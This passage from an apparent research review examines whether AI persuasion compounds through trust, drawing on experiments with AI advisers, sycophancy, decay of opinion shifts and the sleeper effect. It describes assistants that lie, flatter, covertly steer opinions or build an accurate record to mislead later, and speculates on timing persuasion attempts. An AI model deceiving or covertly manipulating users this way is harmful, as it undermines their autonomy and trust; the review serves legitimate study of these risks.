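
Bad advice lowers people's trust in an adviser only if they notice that it's bad. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong, with explanations written to make them convincing. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7, and despite the many wrong answers, the average fell only slightly, from 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end.

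How well people told wrong answers from right ones depended on how they judged them. In about 65% of cases they relied on the explanation, and they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 versus 4.59). When they relied on their own knowledge, they trusted wrong answers much less (4.47 versus 5.76). On the hardest questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. A question about a congestion charge is probably more like the hard questions than the easy ones.

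Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell to about 2 after ten detected errors in a row and rose to 5.8 after ten honest answers. Their definition of a detected error weakens this as evidence that trust erodes and recovers. They counted an error as detected if the person gave the answer a trust rating of 3 or below. A long run of detections therefore picks out people who were giving low ratings to everything, so we would expect their next rating to be low as well.

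The recovery has a similar problem. Each person saw only ten honest answers, randomly mixed into a set of 40. The chance that any of the 205 people saw all ten in a row is less than one in 100,000. So the long "honest" runs must mostly be runs of high ratings, which again predict another high rating.

The comparison from one question to the next doesn't depend on those definitions. Trust was 0.37 points higher when the current answer was right, and whether the previous answer had been right made no detectable difference. General trust in AI also changed little over the session. About 10% of people went from somewhat trusting AI to neutral, and about 11% went the other way. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that people adjust their reliance on an AI adviser only when someone shows them the correct answers.

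*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and Shyam Sundar in which 477 people asked a health chatbot a question and received a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. People found the answer more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. A small icon warning of possible errors didn't lower their trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to check the answer. Those people may have been suspicious already. But if checking does lower trust in a misleading assistant, people who lose the habit of checking because they depend on the assistant would be easier to fool and also more likely to keep trusting it.

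### When people see the push

People also judge a persuader by what others tell them about it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of a belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message also described donations or political statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

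The strongest message reduced persuasion by 28%. It also lowered trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 SD and willingness to have an AI challenge one's opinions again by 0.20 SD. Participants still stayed engaged in the conversation they were in, writing more and arguing more. A general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts had no detectable effect on persuasion, so a warning seems to reduce persuasion only if it makes people suspect bias in a particular political direction.

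Everyone in the experiment had the persuasive conversation, so it shows the effect of an accusation but not how the persuasion itself affected trust. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied how people feel about being persuaded by asking 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a description of a political campaign contacting voters about an issue they cared about. The campaign aimed either to inform or to persuade, and used either a human or a chatbot.

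People trusted the organization behind the campaign less if it set out to persuade, and also if it used a chatbot. In both cases they found the contact less acceptable and a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, as reactance theory predicts. However, the participants were reacting to a description, and someone who dislikes the idea of a campaign chatbot might still talk to one and think it made some good points.

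The descriptions also stated the campaign's purpose openly. An assistant that slips in a sentence about the congestion charge faces no such penalty unless its user works out what it is doing. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people exposed to covert arguments rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, but they did not trust the platform any less.

### Trust in everyone else

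Warnings about false information can make people doubt true information too. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three lowered belief in accurate statements as well as false ones.

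Whether such skepticism protects people depends on how much of what they hear is false. Suppose a warning leads someone to reject 20% of the false claims she would otherwise have believed, and 5% of the true ones. If 5 in 100 such claims are false, she rejects one false claim and almost five true ones. If 25 in 100 are false, she rejects five false claims and fewer than four true ones. The same warning could therefore help someone whose assistant has an agenda and harm someone whose assistant is honest.

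General doubt also gives liars an excuse. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a real recording can say that it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* on more than 15,000 American adults, using reports of real political scandals. Politicians who falsely dismissed a written report as misinformation kept more support than those who apologized or stayed silent. The tactic largely failed against video, and it didn't reduce people's general trust in the media. The experiments predate cheap, realistic AI video, so falsely dismissing a video may work better now.

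The same doubt could benefit an AI assistant. If it had persuaded the woman of something false, and her sister then showed her a newspaper article contradicting it, she could dismiss the article as unreliable or faked and keep both her belief and her trust in the assistant.

Suppose she forms her view of the school merger as a weighted average, giving 10 parts to her prior opinion, 4 to the assistant, 3 to the newspaper and 3 to her sister. The assistant has 20% of the weight. If she becomes skeptical of everyone and halves the weight she gives all three sources, the assistant's share falls to 13%. If she halves only the newspaper's and her sister's weights, it rises to 24%, and if she stops listening to those two, it rises to 29%. General distrust reduces the assistant's influence on her as long as she also distrusts the assistant.

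To find out which of these happens, researchers would need to measure trust in the assistant and in other sources before and after persuasion. If trust in all of them fell, the skepticism would be protective. If trust in the assistant held steady while trust in the others fell, the person would be moving toward trusting only the assistant.

The conspiracy experiments partly test whether growing trust in AI depends on losing faith in institutions, because many conspiracy theories involve distrust of governments and experts. In an exploratory analysis, trust in AI rose both among people the chatbot led toward a theory and among those it led away from one. The first group also came to believe more in other theories, which the chatbot hadn't mentioned, while the second group came to believe less in other theories. The rise in trust in AI therefore didn't depend on losing faith in institutions.

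Accusing one AI system of political bias seems to reduce trust in others too, since the message about ChatGPT lowered trust in chatbots generally. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test whether people would instead turn to an assistant they saw as on their own side. If people did, distrust would lead them to the system most likely to agree with them.

People still start out trusting human advisers more than AI. Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people identical replies to an imagined conflict, labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. The human label raised trust in the adviser's integrity by 1.09 points and in its competence by 0.56. Sycophancy raised each by 0.68. If these effects add, people would judge a flattering AI to have less integrity than a person who criticized them, but about as much competence. They would also be somewhat more inclined to go back to the AI, because sycophancy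 raised that inclination by 0.96 points and the human label raised it by 0.67. So an AI may be able to replace friends as advisers even if people still trust those friends, because friends sometimes tell people they are wrong.

### Agreement, helpfulness and undetected influence

Agreement is the best-supported reason why trust might rise, although much of the evidence is that assistants lose trust when they disagree with people. This poses a difficulty for the loop between belief and trust, which requires people to trust an assistant for changing their opinion, not just for sharing it.

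Seeming helpful probably also matters. In the first conspiracy experiment, people whom the chatbot argued toward a theory thought it gave them more new information than people whom it argued away from one did (6.15 versus 5.14 on a ten-point scale), and they rated its arguments as stronger. Yet 26.5% of its claims were false when it argued for the theory, compared with 11.8% when it argued against it. People who can't check a claim during a conversation may judge it partly by how new and interesting it is, which would favor a chatbot that is free to invent things.

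Influence that people don't notice mainly keeps their trust from falling. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as selecting examples that fit what the user already thinks, rather than as lying. People working on a number puzzle with an unmodified GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds. A user who never sees a counterexample has no reason to suspect anything is missing, so she keeps trusting the assistant as before.

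The woman's assistant began by disagreeing with her, which would probably lower her trust in it. None of these experiments followed people long enough after they changed their minds to see whether an assistant regains such trust by agreeing with their new opinions.

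## Whether trust makes the next persuasion attempt stronger

Suppose the woman did trust her assistant more after the March conversation. The effect would compound only if that trust made the assistant's case for the school merger more persuasive in June. She might think better of the assistant and still judge each of its arguments on the merits. Or she might have followed its advice so readily from the start that extra trust made no difference.

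### What a trusted name adds

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, had Yale students read articles on four current controversies and varied the source named at the end of each. Some students saw an article on atomic submarines credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw the same article credited to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. About 94% of students considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

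Across the four topics, articles attributed to a trusted source changed a net 23.0% of opinions in the direction they argued for, while those attributed to a distrusted source changed 6.6%. The students learned the facts about equally well either way, answering 84% and 82% of the quiz questions correctly, so distrust seems to have kept them from accepting what they read rather than from learning it.

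The main analysis covered only 61 students, and most of the gap came from two topics. On the future of movie theaters, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of such research and concluded that trusted sources are generally more persuasive, but that credibility sometimes makes a source less persuasive.

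One conversation is unlikely to change trust by nearly as much as the gap in trust between *Pravda* and Oppenheimer. Suppose it raised trust by a tenth of that gap, and persuasion rose in proportion. The next article would then change about 1.6 more opinions in every hundred, an 11% increase for a source halfway between the two. So even if being persuaded raises trust, and trust makes the next attempt more persuasive, the effect could compound only mildly.

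### Advisers with a track record

Famous names come with reputations that experimenters can't control. Jones and colleagues instead gave people an unfamiliar adviser and decided how often it would be right. Their four experiments used 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge, on which people did about as well as if they had guessed. One asks whether the water in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. (It falls.)

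Participants first answered all the questions alone and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The first four discussions gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth discussion, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The researchers allowed it to lie and warned participants only that it might not always be correct.

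In the first experiment, 123 students talked to GPT-4.5 and saw the right answer after each discussion. On the last question, GPT-4.5 persuaded 95% of the students it had always given the right answer, 80% of those it had given the right answer half the time, and 61% of those it had given four wrong answers out of four. The researchers had chosen a last question that each student was unsure about, so about 40% would have switched by guessing.

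The gap between the advisers widened as the students learned. Where adviser and student disagreed in the first four discussions, the always-right adviser's success rate rose from 80% to 95%, while the always-wrong adviser's fell from 56% to 35%. Trust can't explain the initial 24-point gap, because neither adviser had a record yet; true answers were probably easier to defend. The later divergence reflects trust, although it comes from an exploratory analysis of a small number of discussions.

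The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody saw the right answers. All three advisers did about equally well on the last question, at 90%, 88% and 89%.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the right answers or not. It also ended with a much harder task for the adviser, talking students out of a correct answer they were, on average, 95% confident in. Some students had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

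| Adviser's record and format | Students saw the right answers | Students didn't see them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, conversation | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong, conversation | 21% | 48% |
| Always right, hint | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong, hint | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the consistently wrong adviser still persuaded 48% of students. The difference between 48% and 38% could be due to chance.

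A good record also made the bare hints more persuasive, even though they contained no charm or reasoning. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may simply have learned how often the adviser's answer was correct, much as they would learn whether to believe a fuel gauge. If so, an assistant could become more persuasive by being accurate, even if nobody grew to like it.

### Spending a good record

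These results support the worry that trust makes later deception easier. After four honest discussions that the students could verify, the adviser talked two-thirds of them out of a correct answer. In the first experiment, where students were less sure of themselves, it persuaded them of falsehoods 96% of the time, though that figure comes from only 24 students. An assistant that is accurate whenever people can check its claims might be very effective at misleading them about things they can't check.

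Students often resisted the adviser's bad arguments, but doing so didn't make them warier of later ones, which is some evidence against the view that influence limits itself. In the third experiment, students without feedback switched to the adviser's answer in 81% of early disagreements when it was true and 48% when it was false. Yet those who had faced only bad arguments were no harder to persuade at the end. The researchers suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

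But people also relied heavily on the adviser before it had a track record. In the fourth experiment, people who knew nothing about GPT-5's record sided with it in 83% of first disagreements. After four correct answers, the figure was 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. The increase was larger, from 74% to 90%, when measured from a baseline better matched for how often the adviser was arguing for the correct answer. That comparison was exploratory, and the evidence for an increase was weaker when the researchers analyzed all the first disagreements together. They conclude that trust in these systems is "lost rather than gained".

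In the third experiment, however, students who got no feedback switched only about 44% of the time overall. Feedback raised that to 67% for the always-right adviser and lowered it to 21% for the always-wrong one, a change of about 23 points in each direction. In the other experiments, persuasion succeeded so often at the start that the rate had little room to rise. Extra trust may therefore matter most when someone is confident enough to resist at first, as the woman was about the congestion charge.

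Some of the difference may come from feedback changing the students' confidence in their own judgment, and not from trust in the adviser. The always-right adviser disagreed with students only when they were wrong, so after each disagreement the screen showed them that they had made a confident mistake, which could have lowered their confidence. Students with the always-wrong adviser saw the reverse.

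When GPT-4.5 had to argue for a falsehood, it gave in to the student in 1.9% of first discussions but 13.3% of fifth ones. Giving in cut its success rate in disagreements from 71% to 8%, so this increase could by itself have hidden a rise of about 7 points in how easily students were persuaded. GPT-5 never gave in, which makes the fourth experiment a fairer test of whether reliance grows.

### Human and AI advisers

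In the fourth experiment, some of the 386 online participants acted as advisers. Everyone who received advice saw the right answers. In the first four discussions, advisers were right either every time or half the time. GPT-5 led people to its assigned answer in 83% of all discussions, compared with 65% for human advisers.

A good record mattered much more for the AI than for human advisers. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people when it had always been right and 55% when it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

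People rated GPT-5 as more reliable if it had always been right (5.4 versus 4.3 out of 7), but a better record made no such difference to ratings of human advisers. This may be because the human advisers often explained correct answers badly. One, for example, claimed that helium lets a balloon "defy gravity". When arguing for a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of discussions, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

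If this holds outside the experiment, an assistant could gain more influence from being right than a friend who is right just as often. The woman's sister might be right about the traffic but say only that she drives that road every day.

### Trust over several weeks

Each of these experiments took a single sitting, but trust in an assistant may take weeks to develop. Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion at First Sight?*, looked for effects of trust on persuasion and of persuasion on trust. In their study, 242 people in the Netherlands got recipes from a text-based assistant over 15 weekdays. On days 5, 10 and 15, the assistant also recommended a lemonade from a little-known brand, and participants rated their trust in the assistant, their opinion of the brand and their interest in buying it.

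People who trust assistants may also tend to like lemonade, so the researchers compared each person's ratings with that person's own average. When someone trusted the assistant more than usual on day 10, they tended to like the brand more than usual on day 15 (coefficient 0.34). Trust on day 5 did not predict liking on day 10, and trust never predicted a later increase in interest in buying. Liking the brand more did not predict higher trust afterward either.

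The study found one of the possible links from trust to persuasion but none from persuasion to trust, and a self-reinforcing loop would need both. Having a recipe assistant suggest a drink is a weak test of the second link, though, because someone who comes to like a lemonade has little reason to change their view of the assistant.

Average trust rose only from 4.76 to 4.81 on a seven-point scale, while the average opinion of the brand rose from 4.55 to 4.91. Growing trust can't have caused much of that second rise. People may have come to like the brand more because they kept seeing its name, and no group got recipes without the lemonade for comparison.

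Stable differences between people also seem to matter in longer conversations about social issues. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) analyzes conversations about climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety from the four-week Talk2AI study. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of how far people said their opinions had changed. Agreeable and extraverted people also reported more change. But most participants remained about as convinced of their original arguments as they had been at the start.

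The measured characteristics of people and conversations explained about 17% of the variation in reported opinion change. Adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 55%, so much of the pattern seems to come from differences that existed from the beginning. Carrillo and colleagues measured trust before every conversation but analyzed it as a fixed trait, so their results don't show whether a person whose trust rose in the second week was easier to persuade in the third.

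The title's claim that models persuade *only* susceptible people is stronger than the evidence, because the study had no control group and asked people to judge their own opinion change. People who enjoy effortful thinking reported more opinion change in Talk2AI, but they were harder to persuade in Jones and colleagues' experiments with reasoning questions, where the researchers recorded answers before and after. Self-judgment may explain this conflict, since reflective people may be more willing to say that a conversation influenced them.

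In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert effect was larger among people who trusted the assistant more, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is only a hint about whether trust strengthens later persuasion.

### Competence, warmth and tailoring

If trust makes people easier to persuade, a company might try to increase it by making an assistant friendlier or more personal. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested this on 407 people in the United Kingdom, using a scenario in which a fictional city planned a flood barrier. Participants read that experts wanted to set money aside for the project's risks, and decided whether to approve the money. A chatbot based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks.

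The chatbot made the same arguments to everyone, but its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis. For some people, it also tailored its explanations to their job, studies or hobbies. The neutral, untailored version was the most persuasive. With warmth alone or tailoring alone, people's confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less on a 100-point scale. With both, the chatbot was about as persuasive as the neutral, untailored version.

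Neither change in style had a detectable effect on trust, so neither worked by changing trust. Trust did predict persuasion, but the direction depended on the kind of trust. People who considered the chatbot competent lost more confidence in the experts, while those who felt emotionally comfortable relying on it lost less. These associations were almost equal in size (0.196 and −0.200 in standardized units), so someone one standard deviation above average on both would have lost about as much confidence as the average person. Since people who scored high on one kind of trust usually scored high on the other, a general rise in trust might have added very little to persuasion.

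Only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted whether people who had first approved the budget later decided against it. In every version, 54% to 60% of them did.

Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after people had made their final decision, which limits what the association between trust and persuasion can show. Someone who has just sided with a chatbot against the experts has a reason to rate it as competent. Persuasion may have raised trust, trust may have strengthened persuasion, or a good argument may have increased both.

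### Accuracy and earlier persuasion

A person may trust an assistant more because it has often been right, or because it changed her mind and now seems sensible to her. Only the second is self-reinforcing persuasion, since a good track record would build trust even if the assistant had never persuaded her of anything. Experiments mostly study the effect of track record, because researchers can set how often an adviser is right but can't choose whom it will persuade.

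Jones and colleagues also controlled for agreement, which can also build trust. Pescetelli and Yeung had found that, without feedback, people come to trust advisers who confidently agree with them. In the new experiments, both the always-right adviser and the always-wrong adviser agreed with each student on exactly two of the first four questions.

Their experiments nonetheless include an accidental test of whether persuasion compounds. Students were randomly assigned to advisers, and the always-right adviser changed more minds in the early discussions because true answers were easier to defend. Among students in the second experiment, who were not told who was right, it won 83% of early disagreements, compared with 53% for the always-wrong adviser. The students with the always-right adviser had therefore changed their minds more often by the time they reached the last question.

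If being persuaded makes people easier to persuade, the group that had changed their minds more often should have given in more readily on the last question, but they didn't. Persuasion on that question succeeded 90% of the time with the always-right adviser and 89% with the always-wrong one. In the third experiment, which left much more room for a difference, the rate was 38% for the group that had changed their minds more often and 48% for the other group.

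This counts against strong compounding over a few minutes, but the test was weak. Each student had only two early disagreements, so the groups differed by an average of only about 0.6 changes of mind per student. The third experiment was also so small that its data are consistent with an advantage of about 12 points for the more-persuaded group. And if trust takes weeks to settle, its effect would not show up in five conversations in a row.

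In the second experiment, the students did estimate that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one (3.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale), even though they had never seen the answers. They may have spotted some of the mistakes, and they may also have judged the advisers by their own new beliefs, as belief-based trust updating predicts. Either way, their better opinion of the always-right adviser didn't make it more persuasive.

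A low opinion of the adviser also gave students limited protection against its influence. In the first experiment, they rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong adviser in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just followed its advice. Questionnaires about trust can therefore be a poor guide to how easily people are influenced, and a rise in reported trust after a persuasive conversation doesn't show that the next conversation will have a larger effect.

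### One concession and the next

The claim that persuading someone once makes it easier to persuade them again long predates chatbots, and salespeople call it getting a foot in the door. For *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser telephoned Californian housewives and asked them a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later, they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the house to list its household products. About 53% of those who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call. In another group, who had only been told about the organization in the first call, 28% agreed, so familiarity alone explained little of the effect.

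In a second experiment, one person asked some homeowners for something small, such as displaying a little sign about safe driving. About two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" billboard on their lawn. Only 17% of homeowners agreed without an earlier request, compared with 76% of those first asked to display the little sign. Even when the first request was to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, nearly half agreed to the billboard.

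Later studies found much smaller effects. Meta-analyses from the 1980s found an average correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, which is a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points if about half of people would agree to the request. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman et al., 1983) reported that nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect.

Trust in the person asking can't easily explain the billboard results, since a stranger made the second request. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to something small start to see themselves as the kind of person who agrees to such things. If so, persuasion would compound without any increase in trust. The woman might come to think of herself as someone who changes her mind when she hears a good argument, which would make it easier for anyone to persuade her, including a rival company's assistant or her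 sister.

However, a person chooses to display a sign, while she may not notice her opinion changing. An assistant that persuaded her gradually might therefore not change her self-image. In *When Manipulation Backfires* (1999), Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger found that people were less likely than usual to agree to a larger request when the same person made it immediately after the small one. An assistant is always the same requester, so it might do better to wait before raising the school merger.

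## Whether influence lasts long enough to build on

If the assistant waits from March until June to bring up the school merger, the woman has three months to drift back to her old opinion of the congestion charge. On the view that belief and trust raise each other, she trusts the assistant more because it agrees with her. The assistant can't gain trust by agreeing with an opinion she no longer holds, so either her new opinion or the trust it produced has to last until June to make her easier to persuade about the merger.

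### What remains after weeks and months

The longest follow-up comes from the comparison of AI and human persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues. In September 2026, five to ten months after participants first took part (median ten), they were asked to rate the same British policies again, and about two-thirds of the original group (2,782 people) did so. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero (−1.1 to 1.9).

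About six-sevenths of the AI effect had therefore faded, but it had lasted at least as well as the effect of human persuasion. The researchers had some reason to expect the AI effect to fade faster. An AI system sends long messages within a second, which leaves people little time to think them over, and opinions formed with little thought tend not to last as long.

Effects on behavior may not last as long. In the same project, talking to an AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity. When the researchers gave them another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on their donations.

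In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of the persuasive effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month. They found that 36% remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

A side experiment that Velez and colleagues ran before their main study provides the most detailed record of how the influence fades. In July 2026 they paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which argued to some that social media is good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. They asked both groups the same five questions that week and in six later surveys. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.168 SD at first, but the effect had fallen to 0.101 SD three weeks later.

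| Weeks after the first survey | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.06 |
| About 9 | 0.03 |

Each estimate could be off by about 0.08 SD in either direction, so the small rise in the seventh week probably means nothing. On one question, people whose assistant had praised social media were less likely to say that scientists consider it harmful. This effect fell by about half in three weeks, then stayed at around 0.1 SD until the eighth week. Their overall judgment of whether social media does more good than harm had barely changed, and it was back to normal by the fifth week. They may have kept a piece of information for longer than the opinion it was supposed to support.

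Velez and colleagues planned a second closing survey but didn't run it, so nobody knows how long the large effect of the overt conversation about universal basic income lasted.

Some effects seem to fade more slowly. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, measured opinions on free trade and legal kidney markets right after a conversation with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, and again 1, 7 and 18 weeks later. The chatbot appealed to consequences, moral duties or emotion, or told stories. All four approaches changed opinions at first, and most of the changes were still there after a week. At seven weeks only the stories had a detectable effect, but at eighteen weeks the four approaches combined still showed a shift. Each group was probably too small to show a faded effect by itself, since the other three approaches are unlikely to have stopped working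 and then started again.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments can last about two weeks. The researchers had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to shift their ratings, and had neutral conversations about another four. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98. It was 6.81 about two weeks later, when 47 of the participants came back. The researchers report that the effect grew, but ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations also fell by 0.17 points over those two weeks, so the study doesn't show that the effect strengthened. The chatbot always pushed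 ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway, although the researchers report that this doesn't explain the result.

An AI may also leave people with the same opinion but less certainty. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 participants. Some had conversations with GPT-4 designed to strengthen or weaken their views on issues such as housing and immigration, while others had a non-political conversation. The conversations designed to weaken views reduced people's confidence in them for up to 21 days, but those designed to strengthen views did not detectably raise confidence.

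A loss of confidence could affect the next attempt at persuasion more than a change of opinion would. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students gave in far more often on questions they were unsure about than on one they were 95% sure of. If the March conversation leaves the woman doubting her view of the congestion charge, a second argument about the charge might move her further than the first did. This compounding would be limited to one topic, so a probe about the school merger would not detect it. Her doubt would also make it easier for her sister to persuade her about the charge.

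### How strong the amplification would have to be

The effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 SD over three weeks, so 60% of it remained. If people lose the same share each week, they keep 84% (the cube root of 0.60) from one week to the next, and the decay rate, d, is about 16% a week. For someone who hears one argument a week, the accumulated shift would keep growing only if the amplification rate, g, were at least 0.16, meaning that each persuasive conversation made the next at least 16% more effective.

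The same calculation gives the required rate for other intervals.

| Time between attempts | Share of the shift lost (d), and so the lowest g for unlimited growth |
|---|---|
| One day | 0.024 |
| One week | 0.16 |
| One month | 0.52 |
| Three months | 0.89 |

The monthly figure is close to the 58% to 64% loss in the 2025 study, which is reassuring because the topics and models were different. But the social media data are uncertain enough that the true weekly loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half.

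No experiment has measured g. In the illustration based on Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, one conversation made the next attempt 11% more effective. That is too little to produce unlimited growth with weekly attempts, and far too little for the woman, whose two conversations are three months apart. But with d at 0.16 and g at 0.11, weekly attempts would still push the accumulated shift to 20 times the effect of the first attempt, compared with about 6 times without compounding.

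These figures assume that shifts in opinion decay exponentially, losing the same share every week, but such shifts rarely decay that way for long. The social media results don't rule out exponential decay, since a curve that falls by 16% a week is well within the margin of error of all seven surveys. But at that rate, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.01 points in ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues still found an effect of 1.9 points. The people and topics differed between the studies, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Most of a shift seems to fade quickly, while a small part lasts.

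If that small part never faded, it would accumulate even without compounding. In the simple model, any positive g would then eventually lead to unlimited growth, though this could take a very long time. If 15% of each shift were permanent, the rest faded by 16% a week and g were 0.02, a person's susceptibility would take about four years of weekly attempts to double.

### The sleeper effect

A message sometimes becomes more persuasive over time. During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and asked for their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks. Hovland's team called this the sleeper effect. Psychologists now use the term for cases where a message from a distrusted source becomes more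 persuasive over time.

Their first explanation was that the soldiers remembered the arguments but forgot that they came from propaganda. Hovland and Weiss's experiment with Yale students cast doubt on this. Over time, the trusted sources lost influence while the distrusted ones kept theirs or gained slightly, yet students could still remember the distrusted sources when asked. Hovland and Weiss concluded that this can happen when an argument comes to mind without its source, even if people still remember the source when asked.

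Other researchers had trouble repeating the result, and a 1973 review by Capon and Hulbert advised assuming that the effect didn't exist. Thomas Cook and his colleagues replied that most of the experiments hadn't tested it fairly. A fair test requires a message that is persuasive by itself and a reason for distrust strong enough to cancel the message's influence at first. That reason must then lose its force before the message does. When experimenters met these conditions in 1978, they found the effect.

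Researchers disagreed partly about what should count as a sleeper effect. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who distrusted the source become more persuaded than they were at first, and by more than any change in a group that never received the message. In a relative sleeper effect, their persuasion may only fade less than that of people who trusted the source. The relative effect is much less surprising, because people who trusted the source were more persuaded at first and so had more persuasion to lose.

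In the 1980s Pratkanis, Greenwald and their colleagues ran 17 experiments to find out when the effect occurs. It mostly appeared when people learned of the reason for distrust after the message rather than before it. The researchers proposed that the message and the reason for distrust act like two opposing messages that fade at different speeds, an account known as differential decay. If the two are about equally strong at first, people don't change their minds. If the reason for distrust then fades faster, the message begins to persuade them.

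Kumkale and Albarracín's (2004) meta-analysis, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, found that people who had a reason to distrust a message became more persuaded over time if the arguments and the reason for distrust had both made a strong impression at first. The increase was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for distrust came after the message.

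### Would a warning about AI wear off?

Telling people that an AI wrote a message doesn't appear to make them distrust it enough to reduce its initial effect, so there would be no lost persuasion to return later. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had. Nearly 95% of the participants given a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds.

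Telling people what an AI is trying to do has more effect than telling them only that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in which a notice that they were talking to an AI made no difference. When the notice also said that the AI intended to persuade them, the shift in their opinions fell from 13.1 points to 6.3. A sleeper effect could in principle undo that protection.

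Under differential decay, the effects of the arguments and the notice fade at different rates. Suppose the arguments' effect of 13.1 points fades by 16% a week, and the notice's opposing effect of 6.8 points fades by 40% a week, which is an invented figure. People who saw the notice would go from a shift of 6.3 points to 6.9 after one week, and back to 6.3 after three. Over the same three weeks, the shift among people who hadn't seen it would fall from 13.1 points to 7.8. Most of the notice's protection would be gone because the unprotected group's shift had shrunk, while the protected group's had barely changed. A notice strong enough to cancel the arguments completely at first would produce a clearer sleeper effect, with the shift rising from 0 to 4.9 points in three weeks.

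No published experiment seems to have tested this by questioning people again weeks after such a notice. There is reason to doubt that a test like that would find a strong absolute effect, because sleeper effects have mostly appeared when the reason for distrust came after the message, and a warning about an AI is most useful before the conversation.

Studies of other warnings suggest that protection does wear off. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) found that warnings on fake news headlines helped only briefly. Belief in the headlines rose over the next two weeks, even when people had seen the warning first. In *Source memory for advertisements*, people found product claims less credible when a label attributed them to an advertisement rather than to independent product testing. By a later test, the label made much less difference. However, average credibility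 ratings had fallen, so the gap may have narrowed partly because people lost confidence in the claims attributed to product testing.

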